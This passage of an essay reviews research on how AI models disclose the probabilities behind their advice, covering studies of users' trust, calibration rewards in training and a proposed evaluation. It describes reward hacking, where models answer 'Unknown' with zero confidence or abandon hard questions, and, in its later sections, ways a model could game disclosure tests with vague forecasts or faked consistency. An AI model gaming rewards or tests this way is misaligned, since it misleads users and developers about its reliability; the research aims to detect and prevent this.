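Percentages can be ambiguous too. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *"A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow"*, asked people in five cities what such a forecast means. The standard meaning is that it rains on 30% of days with a forecast like tomorrow's. New York was the only city where most people chose it. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, many thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area.

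A model's stated confidence causes similar confusion. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans about a chatbot's medical answer marked "85%" or "high confidence". Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between interpretations during the interview.

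"About 1 in 100 people with your symptoms has appendicitis" avoids much of this confusion because it names both the group and the event. Such frequencies also help people combine several pieces of information. Suppose 1% of people with certain symptoms have appendicitis, and a blood test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. Few people can work out from these percentages how likely someone with a positive test is to have appendicitis. The problem is easier when stated for 1,000 patients. Of the 10 who have appendicitis, 9 test positive, and so do 99 of the other 990. So 9 of the 108 people with a positive test, or about 8%, have appendicitis. In a meta-analysis of such problems by McDowell and Jacobs (2017), about 4% of people got the answer right with percentages and about 24% with frequencies.

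Frequencies have no such advantage when people only have to read a single risk. Woloshin and Schwartz (2011), in *Communicating Data About the Benefits and Harms of Treatment*, gave nearly 3,000 American adults the same facts about drugs in different formats, and people understood percentages slightly better than frequencies. An assistant can use both, as in "about 1%, or 1 in 100 people with your symptoms". If it has to combine a base rate with a test result, it should do the calculation itself.

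### What people infer from an ordinary answer

Without a stated probability, users judge an answer's reliability by how it reads, and they do so badly. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 Americans answers from three language models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers also measured each model's internal confidence, based on the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. For a pair of answers, one right and one wrong, the model's confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' normal explanations rated the right one higher only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

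Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at spotting the wrong ones. An assistant that justifies its prediction at length could therefore make the prediction seem more reliable than it is.

Phrases such as "I am not sure" and "I am somewhat sure" changed people's ratings in the right direction. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings of answers whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Better wording can therefore give users some of the information about reliability contained in the model's internal confidence. The three models are now old, so the size of the original gap may not apply to current assistants.

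### Trust in the advisor

People marked down human advisors who said they were "not sure", but not those who gave a probability, a range or a statement that one outcome was "more likely", according to *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018). In its 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event, made a forecast, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisors. Those who chose picked the advisor who gave uncertain advice more often than the one who gave certain advice. These findings are relevant to companies that may worry users will dislike an advisor that admits to uncertainty.

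The studies therefore distinguish uncertainty about the world from doubt about one's own estimate. "Firms like this succeed about 15% of the time" expresses the first, while "I'm not sure, but maybe 15%" adds the second. If people react to AI advisors in the same way, an assistant can disclose a forecast without losing much trust. But an assistant with no good evidence ought to express doubt about its estimate, and it may lose trust by doing so.

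An AI's stated confidence appears to have only a small effect on how much people trust its answers. In the main experiment by Warren and colleagues, 5,151 Americans each saw one chatbot reply about gardening, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some replies included a label, a percentage or a sentence expressing high or low confidence. On average, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence replies at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence replies at 3.62. Before they learned whether the reply was correct, people trusted the chatbot slightly less if it gave a percentage than if it gave a "high" or "low" label.

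Learning the correct answer had a much larger effect. Trust fell by 1.42 points on average when the reply turned out to be wrong, and the drop was larger if the reply had claimed high confidence. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average when the reply was right. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley cite similar research in which an AI system's observed accuracy affected people's willingness to accept its answers more than its stated confidence did.

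If an advisor tells an engineer that a start-up has an 85% chance of success and it fails, the engineer may conclude that the advisor was wrong and ignore its next forecast, even if the advisor is perfectly calibrated. Users can judge the advisor fairly only if they see how often its other 85% forecasts came true.

More trust is also not always better. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a small study by Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles first alone, then with the AI's answer, and finally with an explanation of that answer. The AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% and left their confidence about the same. The explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%. A company that measured only user satisfaction would have counted the explanation as an improvement.

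### When hedging helps

Expressing doubt helps people decide only if the doubt appears mainly where the advice is wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) showed this with 210 people. Participants read exchanges in which a person told an AI model which puzzle piece to place but could not see the piece it picked. With the model's usual messages, participants accepted 78% of the wrong placements and could not tell them from the right ones.

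In another condition, the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece to the message, along with an expression of doubt wherever they knew the placement was wrong. Acceptance of wrong placements fell to 36%, while participants still accepted 74% of the right ones. But a real assistant would have to add doubts without having the correct answers. When the researchers instead added them according to the model's own uncertainty, which was only slightly better than chance at identifying errors, people accepted the hedged placements less often but did not make better decisions.

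Poelitz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues with a similar result. Beginning answers with phrases like "I'm not sure" made people less confident and less likely to accept the answers, but it did not make people more accurate. If an assistant hedges everything equally, people reject good advice along with bad.

Even when a model expresses uncertainty accurately, people may not make better decisions. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of answers to the model's confidence, people got better at judging whether the answers were correct, but they did not answer the questions more accurately. The participants knew little about the topics. Suppose a model gives answer A a 40% chance of being correct and the other three answers 20% each. Someone who knows nothing about the topic should still choose A, just as they would if its chance were 90%. They can learn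 from the probability that A may be wrong, but they can't use it to find a better answer.

Users can benefit from a forecast about their own situation without having a rival forecast. Someone with belly pain who is told that the chance of appendicitis is 4%, for example, only needs to compare that chance with their own break-even probability. Experiments whose questions have fixed right answers therefore probably underestimate how much a disclosed prediction could improve a personal decision. They also don't test whether users would make that comparison, which may be the hardest step.

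### Numbers and reasons

Cohen and colleagues compared probabilities with explanations in two larger experiments. Each group had 20 people. Each person answered ten questions, of which the AI answered six correctly. On verbal logic questions from the American law school entrance exam, written explanations helped much more than probabilities.

| What participants saw | Correct answers | AI errors that participants corrected |
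|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| The answer and its probabilities for each option | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| The answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| The answer and the AI's explanation | 72.5% | 47.5% |

People who saw the AI's explanation did better than the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time, but they still missed more than half of its errors.

The results were different for visual puzzles. People got 24.6% right alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with one of four kinds of AI help. The group that saw probabilities did best, but the differences between the kinds of help could be due to chance. People who read the AI's explanations corrected 16.2% of its errors, the lowest rate of any group, though this difference could also be due to chance.

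One plausible reason is that people can check a verbal argument step by step more easily than they can compare a description of a visual pattern with the picture. If so, an assistant's prediction will be most useful when it comes with reasons the user can check, such as the absence of a fever, because "About 1%, based on your symptoms" gives the user nothing to correct.

### Forecasting with an assistant

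*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment on AI assistants that discuss predictions. In November 2023, the researchers asked 991 people to forecast six quantities for the end of the year, such as the number of commercial flights worldwide, and gave each person a chatbot to consult. One group had GPT-4 Turbo, told to reason like a superforecaster. Another had the same model, told to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model, told not to forecast.

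The average error was 24% smaller with the careful assistant than in the control group, and 28% smaller with the overconfident one. This is puzzling because the overconfident assistant was much worse at forecasting. When the researchers asked both assistants for direct forecasts, the careful one was closer on every question.

The table compares these direct forecasts with the errors people made after talking to the assistants. People's errors are in units of the control group's standard deviation for each question.

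| Quantity | Error in direct forecast, careful | Error in direct forecast, overconfident | People's error, control | People's error, careful | People's error, overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones transport index | 6% | 13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 20% | 471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin network's computing speed | 49% | 57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
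| Commercial flights | 4% | 46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| New AI papers | 55% | 322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles per dollar | 15% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

Schoenegger and colleagues traced much of the puzzle to the Bitcoin question. Many people seem to have confused the network's computing speed, an enormous number, with the price of a bitcoin. The overconfident assistant led people to much higher forecasts, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without this question, the careful assistant reduced errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. However, the researchers excluded the question after seeing the results, and people with the overconfident assistant also did better on the stock index and on flights.

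The error measure may explain part of the remaining benefit. People could enter any number, and some guesses were wrong by several orders of magnitude. A forecast of flights that is 46% too high is a small error by comparison, so even a biased assistant could help a lot by giving people a rough idea of the right size.

That benefit would be smaller for the probability that a start-up succeeds, which must be between 0% and 100%. It would also be of little use to someone near a break-even point, who needs to know whether the chance of appendicitis is 1% or 4%. An overconfident assistant could easily harm such a user.

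The experiment also can't show how much of the improvement came from the numbers. The two forecasting assistants used a much stronger model than the control group's, and they discussed evidence as well as giving figures. A fairer comparison would use the same model in every group and change only whether it states its forecast. The participants were also forecasting rather than making decisions. Although the result is good evidence that discussing numbers with a capable assistant can improve people's beliefs, it is weak evidence that adding a number to advice improves their choices.

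### Patient decision aids

The largest body of trials on giving people probabilities before a personal choice concerns *patient decision aids*. These are leaflets, videos or websites that explain treatment or screening options, usually with the chances of benefit and harm, and help patients work out what matters to them. A Cochrane review by Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024) combined 209 studies with 107,698 participants facing 71 decisions, such as whether to have a joint replaced or be screened for prostate cancer.

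Compared with usual care, the aids raised knowledge scores by about 12 points out of 100. Nearly twice as many patients had an accurate idea of the risks. Patients were about 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that fitted their own values, although the evidence was less certain. Regret about the decision was about the same with and without an aid.

These results answer part of the case that Ben-Shahar and Schneider made against disclosure, citing a study in which few women could apply figures about mammograms to their own risk. People can learn and use probabilities if the information is carefully designed and concerns a choice they are about to make. A patient usually reads one decision aid for one important decision, so their attention isn't divided among dozens of forms.

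The trials don't show that a single sentence in a chatbot's reply would work as well. Most compare a whole decision aid with usual care, so they can't separate the effect of the probabilities from that of the list of options or the questions about values. Experts also check the figures in a decision aid before patients see them, whereas an assistant produces its figures on the spot. And many aids deliberately avoid recommending an option, so using one is closer to replacing advice with a forecast than to adding a forecast to advice.

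The measure of a good choice also partly measures knowledge, because a choice usually counts as informed only if the patient knows the main facts. Some of the improvement would therefore appear even if patients chose the same treatments as before.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of showing users the prediction behind AI advice on a personal choice. Most studies of AI and uncertainty test whether people can tell when an answer is correct. This is more practical because a trivia question has a known answer that is the same for everyone, so researchers can score a participant at once. Whether someone should take a job depends on what they value, the outcome may take years, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

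A laboratory version could avoid these problems by paying participants according to stakes that the researchers set. Suppose a ticket pays $10 if an obscure real event happens, and an AI forecaster with a good record of calibration gives the event a 20% chance. The ticket is worth $2 on average. Half the participants can buy it for $1 and the other half for $3, so their break-even probabilities are 10% and 30%. The assistant isn't given each participant's price and advises everyone as if it were $3, so it tells them all not to buy. This is good advice for the $3 group, but the $1 group would gain $1 on average by ignoring it.

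The researchers would assign participants at random to see one of these:

- "Don't buy the ticket"
- the same advice with "the event is unlikely"
- the same advice with "there's about a 20% chance"
- the same advice with the 20% and the main reason for it
- the 20% and the reason, with no advice.

They could then measure each outcome separately. To test whether participants noticed the prediction, they would ask a few minutes later what chance the assistant had given. To test understanding, they would ask for the highest price worth paying for the ticket, which is $2 for someone who cares only about the average payoff. They would measure trust by how much participants would pay to consult the same assistant again, and decisions by the average value of participants' choices, so that luck with the event doesn't affect the score.

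Another group should see the same advice with a wrong forecast, such as 5%. Participants offered $1 tickets who believed that forecast would reasonably decline to buy, and would lose the $1 gain. Comparing this group with people who saw only the advice would show how much harm the wrong forecast adds. Varying the forecast and the prices would also show whether people respond to the number or follow any advice that comes with one.

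The experiment needs many participants whose circumstances make the advice wrong for them, and such people may be a small minority of ordinary users. If the advice is wrong for one user in ten, and disclosure leads a quarter of those users to correct it, the share of good decisions rises by only 2.5 percentage points. Researchers would need about 5,100 people in each group, making one decision each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 72.5%. If the advice is wrong for every participant and the share who correct it rises from 20% to 45%, about 50 people in each group would be enough. A small experiment that found no benefit among ordinary users would therefore be weak evidence that disclosure doesn't help.

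Lottery tickets are still very different from jobs and illnesses, so a second experiment should involve real decisions, such as which jobs to apply for. An assistant could advise users on this and show a random half of users its estimate of their chance of an interview for each job. Researchers could ask beforehand how many hours each application would take and how much an interview would be worth to the user. Most employers reply within weeks, so the researchers could also check the estimates. Users who saw the estimates should apply less often where the chance is too low to justify their time, and more often where even a small chance is worth it. If they just applied less often to every kind of job, the estimates would have discouraged them without improving their choices.

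## Training and testing models to disclose

Experiments like these need an assistant that already states good predictions, and ordinary training does little to produce one. Developers train assistants partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model answers many questions, a formula or a human rater scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more common. If the score depends only on whether the answer is right, a lucky guess scores as well as a well-founded answer, and the model gets the same score whether it says "I'm certain" or "probably".

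### A reward for calibrated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, made the score depend on confidence too. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, and states a probability *q* that the answer is right. Its reward is

reward = correctness − (*q* − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared part is the Brier score.

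| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 | 0 − 0.81 = −0.81 |
| 60% | 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 | 0 − 0.36 = −0.36 |
| 10% | 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 | 0 − 0.01 = −0.01 |

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 60%, its average reward is 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36, compared with 0.27 if it states 90% and 0.11 if it states 10%. In general, when an answer has a chance *p* of being right, the model gets the highest average reward by stating *p*, and that reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

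Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. With the new reward, the gap was 3 points and accuracy was almost the same (62.1%, compared with 63.0%). Telling the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty reduced the gap only to 34 points. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 46 points after ordinary training and 21 after the new training. That is a large improvement, but the remaining gap means a developer can't assume that calibration learned on trivia will carry over to questions about belly pain.

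The reward needs its correctness term because, with the Brier score alone, a model can get the best possible score, zero, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. An answer with an honestly stated chance *p* of being correct scores −*p*(1 − *p*) on average. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this "confidence reward hacking" and shows that it happens. A small model trained for correctness solved 95% of the easy problems in one mathematics set, while the same model trained on the Brier score alone solved 0.03%. Models that learned to do this sometimes replied only "Unknown" with confidence 0.

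A model can also use the trick selectively. If a developer doubles the Brier penalty but keeps the correctness term, an honest answer with probability *p* of being correct earns 2*p*² − *p* on average, which is negative whenever *p* is below 50%. The model then scores better by giving up on hard questions. On one set of questions, Tan and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 21% to 10% on hard questions and from 63% to 53% on easy ones.

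Forecasts of a fixed event are safer in this respect. The model can't make appendicitis more or less likely by stating a different number, so the Brier score alone is enough. But the problem returns if the assistant chooses which prediction to disclose. A prediction like "There's a 99% chance that you'll still feel some pain in an hour" could score almost perfectly without helping the user decide whether to go to hospital. A developer who rewards accurate disclosures therefore has to decide in advance which event each disclosure must cover.

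### Training on real events

Several groups have applied these rewards to forecasts. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model on past events that it treated as future ones, because waiting for new events would make training very slow. One language model turned about 248,000 news articles into questions, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. A second model removed unsuitable questions and any hints of the answer, which left about 52,000 questions. The forecasting model could read only articles published at least a month before the answer was known.

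The reward designed by Damani and colleagues gave the model little to gain from guessing here. An honest guess with a 10% chance of being right earned only 0.01 on average, so the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. When Chandak and colleagues added another point for a correct answer, the same guess earned 0.11 on average and "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The trained model had only 8 billion parameters but forecast about as well as some much larger ones. Its long-term forecasts also became 44% less inconsistent on a test for guaranteed profits, like the Dutch books described earlier.

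*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) also used real outcomes to improve a model's Brier score by 27% and halve its calibration error. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes training a model on questions that are still open and rewarding it after each event. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let a small model search for its own evidence on more than 2,100 questions from the betting site Polymarket. The model's calibration improved by 30% to 40%, although it came to search less. It forecast better than four leading models in the same set-up, including Claude Opus 4.5.

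A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good, because even when 70% forecasts are well calibrated, the less likely outcome happens 30% of the time. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a model for one outcome can teach it to write reasoning that rationalises that outcome. The explanation users read for a forecast of "about 1%" could then be a rationalisation that the model learned because it once fitted the result.

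### Rewarding what the reader learns

All of these methods train a model to give a good number when someone asks for one, but they don't encourage it to include the number in ordinary advice. Linguistic calibration comes closer to doing that. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

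The training has two stages. In the first, the model writes many paragraphs in response to the same request, and another language model summarises them. If 90% of the paragraphs name one band as the answer and 5% name another, the summary expresses high confidence in the first band and mentions the second as a possibility. The researchers then train the model to write like the summaries.

In the second stage, the model writes a paragraph, and a reader uses it to assign a probability to each possible answer to a question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader assigns to the right answer. It is −0.51 if that probability is 60% and −3.0 if it is 5%. Using people as readers would take too long, so Band and colleagues trained another model to imitate a reader and used human readers only to test the result.

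The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on trivia questions. People who read its paragraphs made much better calibrated forecasts than people who read those of a model trained only to be factual, and their accuracy was similar. Simulated readers also made better calibrated forecasts on biomedical questions, which the training did not include. However, the researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew, whereas real users will combine the assistant's estimate with their own beliefs.

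Applied to advice, this method would reward disclosure directly. A reader who sees only "wait until morning" can't forecast the chance of appendicitis well, and one who sees "appendicitis is unlikely" may guess 20%, a poor forecast if only 1% of such patients have it. The model would get the highest reward for writing "about 1 in 100", because readers would understand that best.

Later work has extended the approach. *LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to improve the confidence estimates that models state in long texts. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a phrase such as "probably" as a range of probabilities that different readers might infer. Its method rewrites a finished answer so that such phrases match a calibrated confidence, which improved calibration by up to 58% without retraining the model. But a disclosure added to finished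 advice may not be faithful to the predictions behind it.

### Errors in belief and errors in action

A model can give bad advice because its probability is wrong or because it acts wrongly on a good probability. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Huaman Sun and three colleagues at Northwestern University, distinguishes these errors by giving models problems in which the researchers know the true probability and state how bad each mistake would be.

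Suppose a missed infection does 9 units of harm and a needless examination does 1, so the break-even probability is 10%. The true chance of infection is 15%, but the model states 5%. Doing nothing causes 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 units of harm on average, and examining the patient causes 0.85 × 1 = 0.85. The stated 5% implies doing nothing, so acting on it adds 0.5 units of expected harm. If the model recommends an examination anyway, the recommendation is inconsistent with its stated probability, but the patient avoids the added harm and gets good advice alongside a misleading number.

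On the simplest problems, leading models that reasoned before answering lost nothing to either kind of error. On harder ones, their remaining losses came mostly from wrong probabilities. GPT-5.5's probabilities were nearly as good without reasoning, but it often failed to act on them. Even when the researchers gave it the probability, it chose the best action only 87% to 90% of the time. A reply given without reasoning could therefore contain a sound estimate and advice that doesn't follow from it.

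The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B with four different rewards. In one task, the model read a clinical note, estimated the chance of a respiratory infection, and decided whether the patient needed further evaluation. In some tests the model decided in a separate conversation, and in others just after stating its probability. The table gives the reduction in average loss, in percentage points of the largest possible loss.

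| What the training rewarded | Total loss, separate conversation | Total loss, same conversation | Loss from wrong probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate probabilities | 2.5 | 3.7 | 7.9 |
| Good decisions | 18.0 | 7.3 | 3.5 |
| Each of these, in separate examples | 15.3 | 8.9 | 6.9 |
| An accurate probability, then a decision that fits it | 4.2 | 11.4 | 7.6 |

Rewarding only good decisions produced the best decisions in separate conversations but improved the probabilities least. Rewarding only accurate probabilities had the opposite result. A developer who trains an assistant on the quality of its advice could therefore get good advice but poor disclosures.

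Training the model to follow its own stated probability worked well when that probability was in the conversation, but helped much less when it wasn't. In a similar task about hail warnings, decisions made in separate conversations matched the stated probability 33 percentage points less often after this training than before. The model seems to have learned to rely on the number it had just written. That is fine for an assistant that always states its estimate first, but the mixture of separate examples looks safer for one that gives advice and shows its estimate only when the user clicks a button.

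The improvements carried over to costs not included in training and to decisions with a third option of deferring. But the researchers could reward the model for matching the true probability because they knew that probability for their data. For a real patient or job, a developer sees at most the outcome.

### Why advice is harder to train

Outcomes often arrive too late to be used in training. The woman considering retraining as an accountant needs at least six years to recover her costs, so a model that advised her today would get its reward in late 2032, when nobody would still be using it. Old records can replace some of the waiting, as they do in forecasting. Hospital records, for example, show which patients with belly pain turned out to have appendicitis. But no archive contains both what thousands of people told an adviser about their marriages and how those marriages went.

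Many outcomes are also visible only for the option the person takes. If the woman considering accountancy doesn't enrol, nobody finds out whether she would have passed her exams. The engineer, however, can see whether the start-up succeeds even if she stays in her old job.

An assistant gets lopsided feedback on its forecasts when people act on them. Suppose it tells 100 people that they have a 90% chance of passing a course, and they enrol. If only 50 pass, the error is obvious and training can correct it. If the assistant tells another 100 people that they have a 10% chance, most of them will stay away, and nobody will learn that 70 would have passed. The few who enrol anyway are probably unusually determined, so their results are weak evidence about the rest. Training on these records would correct overly optimistic forecasts but not overly pessimistic ones, which could produce an assistant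 that discourages too many people.

A forecast can also change its own outcome, since someone who hears "10%" may study less. Only random assignment gives clean evidence on forecasts of what each option would cause, as in the earlier example of couples and counselling. When two options look almost equally good, developers could ask users to let them randomise the recommendation. The user would lose little on average, and the developer would learn what happens under each option. For other decisions, it would be sensible to train models on predictions that anyone can check whatever the user chooses, such as the demand for accountants.

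### Getting models to list what they assume

Training a model to state a prediction is of little use if the model doesn't recognise which prediction matters. Three studies of unstated assumptions offer methods that could help.

In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) ask a model to describe its most likely assumptions about the user, with a probability for each, or to score a fixed list of assumptions from 0 to 1. For example, GPT-4o scored "seeking validation" at 0.8 for a person whose boyfriend had deleted all their photos. People found many of the listed assumptions plausible. When asked to pick the best of a model's 1st, 5th and 10th guesses, they chose the 1st more than 40% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

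An assumption can be plausible without affecting the answer, so the researchers also trained simple detectors, called *probes*, to find patterns in a model's internal activity that went with each assumption. Strengthening or weakening those patterns changed how sycophantic the model was, mostly in the direction the researchers expected, though strengthening the assumption that a user wanted objectivity had the opposite of the expected effect.

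The same method could test a disclosed prediction. A developer could find the pattern inside the model that goes with a high stated chance of appendicitis, strengthen it, and check whether "wait until morning" changes to "go to hospital now". If the stated number rises but the advice stays the same even when the choice is close, the advice probably depends on something other than that number. Outside auditors usually couldn't run this test because it requires access to the model's internals.

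*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) gets models to list the assumptions in the code they write. For instance, a model asked for a login system may store passwords with MD5, a weak method, without mentioning it. Wu defines an implicit assumption as one that the request doesn't state, that the code relies on, and that could be replaced by another that also satisfies the request but makes the code behave differently. The programmer can change an assumption in the list, and the tool rewrites only the code that depends on it.

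This definition fits advice with small changes. "The chance of appendicitis is about 1%" is worth listing if the advice doesn't state it, relies on it, and would change at another plausible figure, such as 4%. That last condition is close to the rule for selective disclosure. Users could also edit the list, for example by replacing "demand for accountants lasts 20 years" with "8 years" to see whether the assistant still recommends retraining.

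Models still miss many assumptions, even in code. On 180 tasks with 676 known assumptions, the best combination of open models scored 0.82 on a scale where 1 means finding every assumption and adding no false ones. When a model's description of an assumption also had to identify the same design decision as the reference list, the best score was 0.66. Finding predictions in advice is probably harder, because a programmer can see in the code that it uses MD5, but the advice "wait until morning" doesn't show the 1% prediction behind it.

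A model may also identify the relevant facts without disclosing them. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated customer service agents that handle shop orders and flight bookings. In one case, a customer wanted to cancel a single item. One agent explained that it could cancel only the whole order, and the customer decided to keep the order. Another agent, which had to write private thoughts before each step, didn't mention this limit, and the customer agreed to the cancellation. Across five models, requiring private thought did not reliably improve results, and more private thought did not reliably lead to longer messages to customers.

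To test whether the missing information mattered, the researchers rewrote one message in failed conversations to include facts from a successful attempt at the same task. This corrected the agent's first change to an order or booking in 11.7% of cases, compared with 6.1% when they only made the message longer. The eventual success rates were about the same, at 20% and 19%. An instruction to tell customers about relevant facts, limits, options and consequences worked better for agents with private thoughts. It raised GPT-4o's success rate from 52.3% to 57.6% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 59.2% to 62.6%.

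Another model simulated the customers, who mostly needed definite facts, such as the size of a refund, which are easier to convey than a probability. Still, the study suggests that developers shouldn't rely on longer reasoning to produce disclosure, and that a simple instruction to disclose is worth testing first.

### A proposed evaluation

No published evaluation seems to test whether disclosed predictions are faithful, accurate and useful all at once. The following procedure is a proposal that combines parts of the studies above with the tests by Yamin and colleagues. For each of many cases, the tester would:

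1. ask for advice as an ordinary user would, and record any prediction that comes with it
2. describe the same case in a fresh conversation and ask only for the probability
3. repeat the request for advice with different stakes until the advice flips
4. compare the disclosed probability with the other two results
5. score the probabilities against what happened
6. show the advice to users, with and without the prediction, and measure their decisions.

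The third step is a *switching-point test*. By the break-even rule, a model should recommend acting if the probability is above 10% when the ratio of benefit to loss, *B*:*C*, is 9:1, and above 20% when it is 4:1. If a model recommends acting at 9:1 but not at 4:1, its advice implies a probability between 10% and 20%. A disclosed probability of 3% fails the test, because it would justify acting only at ratios above about 32:1. The tester can narrow the range by trying a ratio in between. At 6:1 the break-even probability is about 14%, so advice to act would put the implied probability between 14% and 20%.

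Testing low probabilities requires extreme ratios. To check a disclosed 1%, the tester could use 199:1, where the model should recommend acting, and 49:1, where it should not.

Sun and colleagues used a version of this test with nine thresholds. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5.5 always had a single switching point, close to the probability it stated. Qwen 3.6 without reasoning had a single switching point in only 45% to 71% of cases, depending on problem difficulty. When a model's advice goes back and forth as the stakes rise, there is no implied probability to compare with the stated one, and the tester should record that as a separate kind of failure.

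A model may also switch at the wrong point because it doesn't fully adopt the stakes in the prompt, as Yamin and colleagues often found. The tester can check for this by running control cases with the probability given in the prompt. If the given chance is 15% but the model behaves as though it were 30%, the problem is how it handles the stakes, and a mismatch in the main test wouldn't show that the disclosed number was false.

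Together, the results can identify different faults. In every case in the table below, the advice flips between 9:1 and 4:1 and the model has passed the control test.

| Disclosed with the advice | Stated in a fresh conversation | Share of similar patients who had the condition | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12% | 12% | The model fitted the number to its advice |
| 3% | 3% | 12% | The advice uses information that the stated number leaves out |
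| 3% | 3% | 3% | The number is accurate, but the advice exaggerates the risk |
| 12% | 12% | 3% | The disclosure is faithful but inaccurate |

Advice about an amount needs a slightly different test. In Merton's model, an investor holds no stocks once a safe asset pays as much as stocks are expected to return, however much the investor dislikes risk. The tester could therefore vary the prompt, raising the interest rate a client is offered on a safe account. If the assistant still recommends some stocks at 7% but none at 9%, its advice implies that it expects stocks to return between 7% and 9%. The prompt should say that the account is a special offer to this client, because a general rise in interest rates might also change the assistant's forecast for stocks.

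The cases for the fifth step should come from records of events after the model's training data ends, because the model may have memorized the answers to earlier ones. The last step could use the lottery tickets or job applications from the previous section. A disclosure could pass every other test and still fail this one if users ignore it.

### How a model could game the tests

If developers train a model on these tests, it may learn to score well without telling users anything useful, for example by making vague forecasts. After Band and colleagues trained their model, it made more claims that were true but less precise. In a short biography of a racing car designer, it wrote that it was unsure whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. An assistant could likewise write "your symptoms may change", which is hard to mark as wrong. The tester should specify the event and the deadline beforehand,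 and have a reader turn the assistant's words into a probability, so that a vague statement scores poorly.

A model could also give everyone the base rate, which is calibrated but not specific to the user. Scoring the improvement over the base rate exposes this, but the switching-point test doesn't if the model also gives everyone the advice that fits the base rate. A model that stated 50% for every event and advised accordingly would pass that test too, so training should never reward agreement between the number and the advice by itself.

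Fresh conversations make it harder for a model to adjust its numerical prediction to match its advice. But a list of how bad each outcome would be doesn't look like a normal request, and a model might learn to be consistent only when it sees one. Testers can instead convey the stakes through ordinary details. One version of a message might say the hospital is across the road, and another that it is two hours away and the children are asleep. This is less exact, since the tester has to estimate how much those details change the stakes, but the advice should at least change in the right direction.

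Developers will be tempted to rely on human ratings, which arrive at once, while outcomes may take years. If raters prefer a confident "you'll be fine" to "about 1 in 100", training on their ratings will make the assistant sound surer than it should. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), which concerns how rewarding pleasing answers can damage calibration, suggests subtracting a penalty equal to the difference between the model's probability and the outcome. That penalty would make the problem worse. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, a probability of 70% receives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while a probability of 100% receives only 0.30. Squaring the difference, as in the Brier score, reduces the penalty for 70% to 0.21 and leaves the penalty for 100% at 0.30, so the accurate probability receives the lowest penalty.

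Raters can still judge whether a disclosure is clear and covers what the user needs to know, but developers should score the probability only against outcomes. They should also keep the switching-point test out of training, because a model that has never been rewarded for passing the test has had less opportunity to learn to fake a pass.
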